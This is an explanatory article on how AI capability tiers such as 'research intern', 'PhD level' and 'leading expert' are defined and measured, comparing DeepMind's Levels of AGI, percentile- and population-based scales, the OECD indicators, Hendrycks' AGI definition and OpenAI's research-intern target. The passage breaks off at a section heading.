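# Capability tiers for AI systems: defining intern, PhD and leading-expert levels and measuring the gaps between them

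## What capability tiers are and what they compare

A capability tier is a named level of AI performance defined by comparison with a group of people, such as interns, PhD holders or the leading experts in a field. AI companies, evaluators and forecasters use these names as shorthand for what a system can do. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". A press release for the International AI Safety Report, carried by the news agency AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), said that the leading systems of 2025 exceeded "PhD-level expert performance" on science benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Researchers dispute what that phrase means.

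Nobody can check either claim, or compare one with the other, without knowing four things:

- the reference group, meaning the people who serve as the comparison, for instance all adults, licensed lawyers or the staff of one laboratory;
- the tasks that the people and the AI system both attempt;
- the conditions, meaning how much time, which tools and how much help each side gets;
- the success criterion, meaning the rule that decides whether a piece of work counts as done, such as a pass mark or a client's acceptance.

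A change in any of these can move a system up or down a tier while the system itself stays the same.

Researchers choose different reference groups. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, consider both the whole adult population and a sample of experts. They note that data on average adults are easier to get, but that experts are the more useful comparison where safety or money is at stake. A study of cybersecurity risk, in their view, should look at expert programmers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the world population, because AI researchers have too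 often tested whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators and online crowd workers. The human baseline is the chosen group's measured performance on the same tasks as the AI system, so each of these choices would produce a different baseline.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Romero and colleagues report that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant field averaged about 70% and the best models scored 85 to 88%. They also cite a test of AI agents that search the web, in which the best systems reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Both results are from the same period, so the best AI systems of the time could be accurately described as "above expert level" or "below human level", depending on the test.

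Whether an AI system outperforms human experts can depend on how long they have to work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites figures from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index for RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. With two hours to work, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Newer systems have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures don't show who would win today.

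### A worked example

Suppose that a test has 100 questions about commercial contracts, each worth one mark. Everyone gets three hours and no outside help. An AI system scores 70. The examiners have already given the same test to two groups of people, trainee lawyers and contract specialists, and the marks in each group follow the usual bell shape. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reference group | Median mark | Standard deviation | Where a mark of 70 falls |
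|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee lawyers | 60 | 10 | 1 standard deviation above the median, ahead of about 84% of the group |
| Contract specialists | 80 | 5 | 2 standard deviations below the median, ahead of about 2% of the group |

The median is the score of the person in the middle when the group is ranked by score. A percentile is the percentage of the group who scored lower, so the AI system is at the 84th percentile of trainees and about the 2nd percentile of specialists. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the group's average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

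The AI system's score is ten marks from the median of each group. That is one standard deviation for the trainees, whose results vary a good deal, and two for the specialists, whose results are close together. Similarly, the two medians are twenty marks apart, which is two of the trainees' standard deviations or four of the specialists'. Anyone who states a gap in standard deviations therefore has to say which group's standard deviation they used.

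"Specialist level" is also ambiguous. It could mean matching the median specialist, which takes 80 marks, or matching the weakest person who still holds the job. About one specialist in fifty scores 70 or less, so a company could defend the label by using the second, more lenient definition. A client with a stricter criterion, such as no serious errors in a review, might reject the work of the AI system and of quite a few specialists.

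A system's percentile stops rising once it beats everyone in the sample, but its score in standard deviations above the average can keep rising until it reaches the test's maximum. In a bell-shaped distribution, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the average and the 99.9th is 3.1, so a gap of less than one percentile point can correspond to a considerable difference in performance.

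### An order without distances

The tiers "intern, PhD, leading expert" form an ordinal scale, which ranks the levels but doesn't specify the distances between them. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales by what a person can legitimately do with their numbers in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). His classic example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals. Any numbers that preserve the order will work, so numbering the three tiers 1, 2, 3 is no more correct than numbering them 1, 2, 10.

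Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale. Equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Length and duration are ratio scales, which have a true zero, so a task of eight hours is twice as long as one of four.

The type of scale limits which statistics are appropriate. For example, evaluators might rate two AI systems in three fields, with 1 for intern, 2 for PhD and 3 for leading expert. System X gets 1, 1 and 3, and System Y gets 2, 2 and 2, so Y has the higher average, 2 against about 1.7. If the evaluators decide that leading experts are far above everyone else and change the 3 to 10, the order of the tiers stays the same, but X's average rises to 4, above Y's. The medians remain 1 for X and 2 for Y. This is why Stevens allows medians and percentiles on ordinal scales but reserves averages and standard deviations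 for scales with equal intervals.

He saw little point in outlawing the practice, since psychologists broke the rule constantly and often got useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Job titles don't indicate the size of the steps. If a system passed from intern to PhD level in one year, it does not follow that it will reach leading-expert level in one more, or that a PhD-level system is halfway from intern to expert. Test marks partly share this problem. The standard deviations in the contract example assume that the step from 60 to 70 marks is as large as the step from 80 to 90, whereas the percentiles depend only on the order of the marks.

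Evaluators can design a scale so that distances between levels have meaning, at least within one ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) presents levels of mental demand in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. But a shared level number, like a shared job title, does not make two abilities equal. The scale's designers do not assume that level 4 in working memory equals level 4 in theory of mind (the ability to infer what other people think).

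### Quality, difficulty and independence

Job titles also combine three separate things: the quality of the finished work, the difficulty of the task, and the worker's independence, or how much direction and correction they need along the way. Evaluators often express difficulty as the time or training a person would need for the task. In a human career, all three tend to rise together. Senior staff get harder problems, solve them better and work with less supervision, so an employer loses little by using one title for all three.

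An AI system can advance on one of these and stay behind on another. It might write a flawless summary of a simple document, which is high quality at low difficulty, or solve a problem worth several days of expert work only because a researcher corrected it twice. The second case is common. OpenAI reported that, over six months of use by its own researchers, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

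Labour economists have to distinguish difficulty from independence, because saving an employee's time affects a workforce differently from replacing it. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) estimates the two separately. Time savings are the percentage of a worker's present time on a task that AI could save. Independent completion is the percentage of the task that AI could finish to an acceptable professional standard without a person doing or redoing the work. Work still counts as independently completed if a person briefly checks its quality, but not if they substantially revise it.

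If a legal memorandum takes a lawyer five hours to write, and an AI system drafts it but the lawyer then needs two hours to rewrite the whole draft, the time saving is 60% and the independent completion is zero. A reader told that AI "does 60% of the work" could easily conclude that 60% of the memoranda no longer need a lawyer. The definitions are still useful, but the procedure's percentages are judgements rather than measurements, because they are estimates by a language model playing the part of a labour economist.

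### Uneven profiles and harnesses

A job title implies a range of abilities. People who hire a chemist with a doctorate expect someone who can also read a floor plan, remember yesterday's meeting and notice when an instrument gives an absurd reading. AI systems combine very strong and very weak abilities in a way that no human professional does, which researchers call an uneven profile or jaggedness. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an example from the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, in which robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks while software agents' benchmark scores are rising rapidly.

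Humans are uneven as well. Morris and colleagues therefore call a system jagged only so far as its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the typical human pattern. Their method expresses each result as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

z = (score of the model − human average) / human standard deviation

They illustrate it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. The model scored 13.20, which gives z = 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model's 41% gives z = −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model is in roughly the top 3% on the AIME and the bottom 16% on ARC-AGI-1. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 on the AIME and 0.47 on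 ARC-AGI-1.

The jaggedness index is the spread of a model's z-scores across tasks, and it fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. A value of zero means that a system is equally far above or below people on every task, so a uniformly bad system would also score zero.

Morris and colleagues offer the example only as an illustration, and it has weaknesses. They treat the people behind the mathematics average as experts but don't say the same of those behind the puzzle average, so the two z-scores may not share a reference group. The tests also have different ceilings. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on the AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would still get an index of about 0.47, despite showing no weakness on either test.

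Performance can also be uneven within what looks like a single skill. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how slight changes in the phrasing, formatting or length of the input can make a system fail where it had succeeded. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use because the user cannot tell in advance which requests will fail, and a tier rating based on average performance does not reflect this unpredictability.

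Performance also depends on the harness, which is the software around a model, including its tools, memory and instructions, that lets it work on a task. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a test of the model alone would not represent what people use. They concede that the same model then seems more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures little of its memory. At a minimum, Burnell and colleagues require that the people in the human baseline get the same tools. Morris and colleagues instead start by comparing the model alone with unaided people, which they describe as a simplification.

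When tiers are named after jobs, it is better to compare the whole system than the model alone, since lawyers and researchers don't work unaided either. The stated conditions should then include the harness, because the same model may fall into different tiers with different harnesses.

### What people use tiers for

Despite these difficulties, tiers are popular because most people have some idea of what an intern or an expert can do, but almost none of what a 70% benchmark score implies. Companies use tiers to set public targets. In an October 2025 livestream, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. A vague success criterion makes such a target vague too, and the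 company that sets the target usually also decides whether it has met it.

Safety thresholds attach consequences to a named level. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a level in the company's own safety rules, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. For safety, a model's strongest ability matters more than its average, since one dangerous skill is enough to cause harm. For labour planners, a system's weak abilities matter more, because a single one can keep a person in the job, and planners need to know how much supervision the system still requires. Forecasters need to write down all four parts of the claim before they give a date for "PhD-level AI", because two forecasters who agree about the future of the technology can otherwise name years that are a decade apart.

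## Scales based on the share of people an AI outperforms

A tier is easier to check when its definition states what share of a reference group the AI system must outperform. Researchers have proposed several such scales, which differ mostly in their reference group: people who already have the skill in question, adults with a secondary education, or the whole world population.

### Levels of AGI

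Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published one such scale in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI. They found one popular definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, ambiguous because it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

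Their own scale has two axes: performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems, as rated in 2023 | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
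|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models at short essays and simple coding | None |
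| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | None |

Level 4 was "Virtuoso" in the first version. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence.

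Morris and colleagues made these ratings in September 2023 and called them approximate because no standard set of tasks existed. They judged the language models of the time to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they placed the models at level 1 overall. The ratings, including "none" in the last column, apply only to systems of that year.

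Six principles lie behind the scale:

1. Capabilities matter, not processes. A system doesn't have to think like a human or be conscious to reach a level.
2. Generality and performance both count. Two researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a system also has to be reliably correct.
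3. The tasks are cognitive and metacognitive, not physical. A system needs no body, but it must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask a person for help.
4. Potential counts, not deployment. A system that could do a job has reached the level even if laws or social objections keep it out of use.
5. Test tasks should have ecological validity, meaning that they resemble things people value in real life, even where this makes automatic scoring harder.
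6. The scale describes a path instead of a single endpoint, much as the car industry's levels of driving automation do.

The sixth principle allows for competing definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place the system Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described at the Emerging level. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fits Exceptional better, and many other definitions correspond roughly to Competent. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be using definitions three levels apart.

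Autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because the owner of a very capable system can still keep it under close control.

### Who is skilled, and at how many tasks

For every level above Emerging, the reference group is adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of English writing, where testers would compare a system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. The boundary is less obvious for other skills. "People who can program" might include anyone who has finished a beginners' course, or only those who program for a living.

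Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 adults can program at all, that 20 of those 200 are professionals, and that an AI system outperforms everyone except the ten best professionals.

| Reference group | People the system outperforms | Share | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional programmers | 10 of 20 | 50% | Competent |
| Everyone who can program | 190 of 200 | 95% | Expert |
| All adults | 990 of 1,000 | 99% | Exceptional, if the rule about skill did not exclude this group |

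Morris and colleagues seem to have misapplied their own scale when they rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its images were better than most people could draw. Expert (level 3) requires a comparison with skilled people, and most people can't draw well. They also thought the system might be only Competent in practice, since few users could write the prompts that brought out its best work. That rating is hard to reconcile with the principle of rating potential rather than deployment.

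The top level, which requires outperforming every human, is hard to verify in fields without world rankings. Chess has public rankings and a world champion, so the claim is fairly easy to test there. Contract drafting and experimental design have no world ranking, and a system that beats everyone in a sample might still lose to someone outside it.

The number of tasks a system must pass is even less settled. A Competent general system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't give a figure for "most", but they expect it to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, because intelligent people also fail at some things. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that passing a "majority" of the tasks is enough for practical purposes. A system that passes 60 tasks out of 100 would be Competent by the second standard but not by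 the first.

They also do not list the tasks. They propose a living benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Anyone could then show that a system is below a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot.

"Competent" (level 2) is also harder to reach than the name suggests. The reference group changes with each task, so a Competent general system has to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and so on through most cognitive work. No single person can do that, so a level 2 system would be more capable than an average adult.

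### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included three of the 2023 authors, proposed a procedure for measuring general ability. They replaced the open-ended list of tasks with ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech, movements and computer actions
- attention
- learning
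- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several basic faculties. Burnell and colleagues took the list from research on humans and regard it as a hypothesis. AI systems may not need some human faculties, and may have others that humans lack.

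The procedure has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private, or "held out", because a system trained on the questions could repeat the answers without having the ability being tested. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs tasks in several formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. The tasks should also range from easy to very hard for humans, because AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy.

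Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles instead of one overall level.

Evaluators could get one score per faculty by averaging the results of its tasks or by using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Either way, Burnell and colleagues want the scores to come with a margin of error, because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats a task, and a test meant for attention may partly measure something else.

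Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This understates how unusual such a profile would be in a person. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them (0.5 to the power of 10). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but still less than half. For a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, they recommend further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They preferred the 99th percentile to the best score in the sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

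#### A different reference group

The 2023 levels use a different group of skilled people for each task, while the 2026 framework uses the same representative sample of adults with a secondary education for every task. The two groups are nearly the same for reading a newspaper article, but for reading an X-ray, the 2023 group would be people trained to do so, and almost nobody in the 2026 sample would have that training.

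The 2026 group is easier to define and recruit, but it separates professional tiers poorly. If one adult in 100 had a doctorate, a representative sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, in different subjects, and probably no leading expert in any given field. On a test of specialist knowledge, an ordinary PhD holder and the best researcher in the field could both be above the 99th percentile of such a sample. A system could have an excellent profile and still do worse than the median professional in a particular job. Burnell and colleagues accept that their tests cannot replace trials on the work someone wants a system to do.

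Their published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests exist for some areas, including problem solving and perception, but coverage is poor elsewhere. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, Google DeepMind invited outside researchers to fill the largest gaps through a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes. The contest covered five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Submissions closed in April 2026, and the organisers promised results for 1 June.

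### Levels calibrated on the world population

Romero and colleagues use the largest possible reference group, everyone alive. They rate the difficulty of each question by the share of humanity that could answer it, instead of using a percentile on a test. A percentile depends on the test's mix of easy and hard questions, so it loses its meaning when evaluators replace the test with a harder one.

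#### Annotating what a question demands

The method builds on ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. ADeLe has 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention, modelling other people's minds and five areas of knowledge, from everyday customs to the natural sciences. Two of the dimensions, atypicality and volume, describe the task more than whoever does it. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before in books or on the internet, and volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the task.

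A written guide describes each level of each dimension. A large language model reads a question and its scoring rules, then uses the guide to give the question a level from 0 to 5 or more on all 18 dimensions, without seeing how any AI system answered. A long but simple proofreading exercise might get a high level for attention and a low one for knowledge, while a short question about a rare disease might get the opposite. Evaluators can then see which levels a system can handle on each dimension, whereas an ordinary benchmark would give them only an overall percentage.

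ADeLe defines its levels with descriptions, so level 3 in attention may be rarer among people than level 3 in knowledge. Romero and colleagues try to correct this by tying all the levels to the same population.

#### From success rates to levels

They begin with questions that people have already answered. Their sources are:

- PISA, the international school tests for 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for two younger school grades
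- ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests
- the reasoning test in UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older British adults
- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States

None of these groups represents the world population. Romero and colleagues therefore give a language model the question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and ask it what percentage of the world population would succeed under similar conditions. The instructions mention that people differ in age, schooling and health, and that adults forget what they learned at school.

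The estimated probability of success, p, becomes a level L through a logarithm with base B:

L = −log_B(p), which is the same as p = 1 / B^L

About 1 person in B^L can answer a question at level L. The original ADeLe scales assume B = 10, so everyone succeeds at level 0, one person in ten at level 1 and one in 100 at level 2. At level 5, one person in 100,000 succeeds, or about 80,000 people in a world of eight billion.

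In one PISA question, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. If the language model estimates that 8% of all people would succeed (an invented figure), the question's level with B = 10 is −log₁₀(0.08), or about 1.1. A question that only 0.8% could answer would be one level higher, because each level up means a tenth as many people succeed.

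Romero and colleagues also use a second version of the formula, which adds half a level to every result. The version above fits their verbal description of the bands, in which 10 to 100% of people succeed between levels 0 and 1.

#### Estimating B

To test whether 10 is the right base, Romero and colleagues estimate B from the data, one group of related dimensions at a time. For knowledge, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for knowledge. They average the estimated difficulty of the questions at each annotated level and fit a straight line to the averages. If difficulty rises by m per level, B = 10^m. For knowledge, m is 0.71, so each level is about five times as rare as the one below.

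The table below gives the fitted bases. R² is the share of the variation in the averages that the line accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The last column gives the result of the 1-in-B^L rule for level 3.

| Dimension | B | R² | People who succeed at level 3 under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 31.95 | 0.65 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17.19 | 0.86 | 1 in 5,100 |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | – | *1 in 1,000* |
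| Metacognition | 6.70 | 0.64 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.08 | 0.77 | 1 in 130 |
| Conceptualisation | 3.17 | 0.98 | 1 in 32 |
| Atypicality | 2.99 | 0.12 | 1 in 27 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.74 | 0.57 | 1 in 5 |
| Comprehension | 1.60 | 0.43 | 1 in 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.26 | 0.67 | 1 in 2 |

If these figures are even roughly right, equal ADeLe levels mean very different things. A system at level 3 in both attention and comprehension would be doing something extremely rare in one and quite ordinary in the other. Romero and colleagues suggest moving the high levels of volume and attention up and those of comprehension and spatial reasoning down. They see no need to change metacognition or knowledge. That judgment is generous, because at level 5 a base of 5.08 means one person in about 3,400, while a base of 10 means one in 100,000.

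#### How far the calibration can be trusted

The idea is more convincing than the current estimates. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for atypicality explains almost none of the variation. The slope for modelling other people's minds was negative, which would mean that people find harder questions easier, probably because there were too few questions at levels 3 and 4.

The base also records only a line's slope, not its starting height. The line for spatial reasoning starts almost two levels up. It implies that only 1 to 3% of the world population would solve a level 1 spatial question, depending on which version of the formula applies, whereas the 1-in-B^L rule gives 79%. The last column of the table is therefore better evidence of how quickly success rates fall from one level to the next than of how many people succeed at level 3.

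The extrapolation to the world population is a more basic weakness. Romero and colleagues tested it by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people or the inhabitants of one country, and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the five models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, and their predictions had a correlation above 0.92 with the true success rates. But using the subgroup's own success rate as the prediction, without a language model, gave an average error of 7 points and a correlation of about 0.95.

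On TIMSS, the models were wrong by 12 to 16 points, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.71. The subgroup's unadjusted results had an error of 13 points and a correlation of 0.83, so the models' adjustments mostly made the ranking of the questions worse. The models did reasonably well for one cluster of countries that included the United States, England and Australia (a correlation of 0.59), but the correlation was only 0.02 for another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret the pattern as sensitivity to cultural distance rather than random error, but a systematic error of this kind is hardly less of a problem for a scale that is supposed to represent the world.

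These checks do not test the last step, because nobody has measured the world population's success rates. The models' estimates of these rates vary widely. On TIMSS, the world estimates from DeepSeek v3.1 differed from the students' actual results by 9 points on average, and those from the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. For example, with B = 10 and a student success rate of 60%, a world estimate 9 points lower gives level 0.3, and one 44 points lower gives level 0.8.

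School tests also contain few questions that only one person in 100,000 could answer, so the scale has the least data at the top, where PhD holders and leading experts would be. The world population also includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this can make "human level" easier to reach than it would be with a sample of healthy, educated adults. They answer that the population only fixes the units, as a convention fixes the length of the metre. Evaluators could then place lawyers, students or AI systems on the same scale. If the estimates were reliable, that would be a considerable advantage over percentiles, which change with every new reference group.

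### Scales built on described abilities

Other designers define each level by what a system must be able to do or which tests it must pass, rather than by the share of people it outperforms, and use human ability as a general guide.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published AI Capability Indicators in nine domains. These are problem solving, language, creativity, social interaction, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, object handling, and robot intelligence.

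Experts wrote descriptions of five levels for each domain. In language, keyword search is at level 1 and essay scoring is at level 3. A level 5 system captures tone and humour, keeps learning throughout its life and can learn any language from a small amount of data. Few if any people could learn languages that way, so level 5 does not correspond to a particular percentile of humans, and only the descriptions indicate how far apart the levels are.

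The OECD put the most advanced language models at about level 3 for language and ChatGPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. Sony's robot dog AIBO also got level 2 for social interaction, although its strengths are having a body and a basic identity, while ChatGPT is better at solving social problems. In problem solving, language models could accept problems phrased in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1. These ratings come from the GPT-4o period and are out of date. The level descriptions may last longer because they don't depend on a sample of people, but the OECD still calls the indicators a beta version and expects to revise them with AI researchers and psychologists.

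*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead sets a fixed standard, defining AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each domain contributes up to 10 percentage points to a score out of 100%.

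| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still listed only these two models. The table therefore compares a 2023 model with a 2025 model and does not show how current systems perform.

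GPT-5's total of 57% is a sum of points for meeting written standards, not the share of adults it outperformed. Graders decide whether a system meets each standard, so two careful graders can reach different totals. The "well-educated adult" is also a more demanding benchmark than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents mastery of all the tested areas, not merely a college degree. They deliberately leave out specialised professional know-how, so a system could reach 100% without being able to do the work of a lawyer or a chemist, and it could excel at one of those jobs with a much lower total.

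Equal weights allow strength in one domain to make up for failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the calculation instead, using the generalised mean of the domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

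M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. Scores of 100 and 25 in two domains give 62.5 with p = 1, 50 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean) and 40 with p = −1 (the harmonic mean). Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. This gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%, compared with ordinary averages of 27% and 58% (one point above the total in the table).

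A low score reasonably reflects that a system with no long-term memory is far from general, but the exact figure of 24% deserves less confidence. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with a score of 1 out of 100 would raise the geometric mean to nearly 40%, although the system's memory would be just as bad in practice.

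## Tiers named after research jobs, from intern to automated researcher

AI laboratories also name tiers after jobs their own employees do, such as research intern or research engineer. These tiers compare AI systems with the staff of one company, whose work outsiders rarely see. OpenAI has used job names for its public targets, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used them in their safety rules, which can require the company to add safeguards when a system reaches a given level.

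### OpenAI's five stages of 2024

OpenAI's first public ladder mostly did without job names. In July 2024 the company showed its employees a scale of five stages, which Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes:

1. chatbots that can hold a conversation
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no tools
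3. agents, which can take actions
4. systems that can aid invention
5. systems that can do the work of an organisation

OpenAI told staff that it was at level 1 and close to level 2. Only level 2 uses a human reference group, and its conditions are lenient because the problems are "basic" and the person with the doctorate has to work without a computer or reference books. Level 3 concerns what a system can do, not how well it reasons, so an agent that reasons poorly could reach level 3 without passing level 2. The definition of level 5 doesn't specify the kind or size of organisation.

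Goldman also pointed out that AGI was not on the scale. The omission mattered commercially because OpenAI's licence to Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

### The targets for 2026 and 2028

In October 2025, Altman set targets of an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. Both targets refer to one field of work, and neither came with a test or a pass mark.

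In a human career, an internship usually comes before a doctorate, but OpenAI expected its systems to reach doctorate level first and intern level about two years later. This order makes sense only because the two labels refer to different abilities, and a system can answer a doctoral exam question long before it can keep a small project on course for several days. The "Reasoners" stage concerns the quality of answers to short problems, while the intern target concerns work that continues for days, with files to manage and experiments that fail.

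The description of the first target changed. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days. By September, the description was of an intern working "under human direction". This looks like a retreat from the March wording, though Altman had originally spoken of an assistant, which also implies human direction.

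The 2028 target is even less specific. Heaven reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI's September post describes an automated researcher that advances deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) while people supervise it. Either a data centre full of independent agents or a single supervised researcher might count as meeting the target, though the two could be achieved years apart.

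### What "research intern" means

OpenAI defines its research intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction". It adds that these include "tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days".

A task is well defined when somebody has already decided what to find out and how to recognise a good answer, as in "Train this model with twice the batch size and report the change in error rate." Much of a researcher's skill lies in turning vaguer requests, such as "Find out why the model gets worse on long documents", into well-defined tasks, and OpenAI's definition leaves that work to people.

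"Under human direction" doesn't limit how much direction the system may need. It covers a researcher who writes one page of instructions and reads the result two days later, but also one who corrects the system every twenty minutes and might have finished the work sooner alone.

The phrase "a few days" sets a higher bar than the job title implies, because it refers to a skilled researcher's time, and a real intern might need weeks for the same task. But the definition requires only that some of the system's tasks be this long. It sets no success rate, so a system that completed one such task in ten would still qualify.

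The definition also leaves out learning. Companies hire interns partly because they improve over a summer and may become permanent staff, but a system could meet OpenAI's definition without getting any better at the job over three months.

### The evidence that OpenAI met its target

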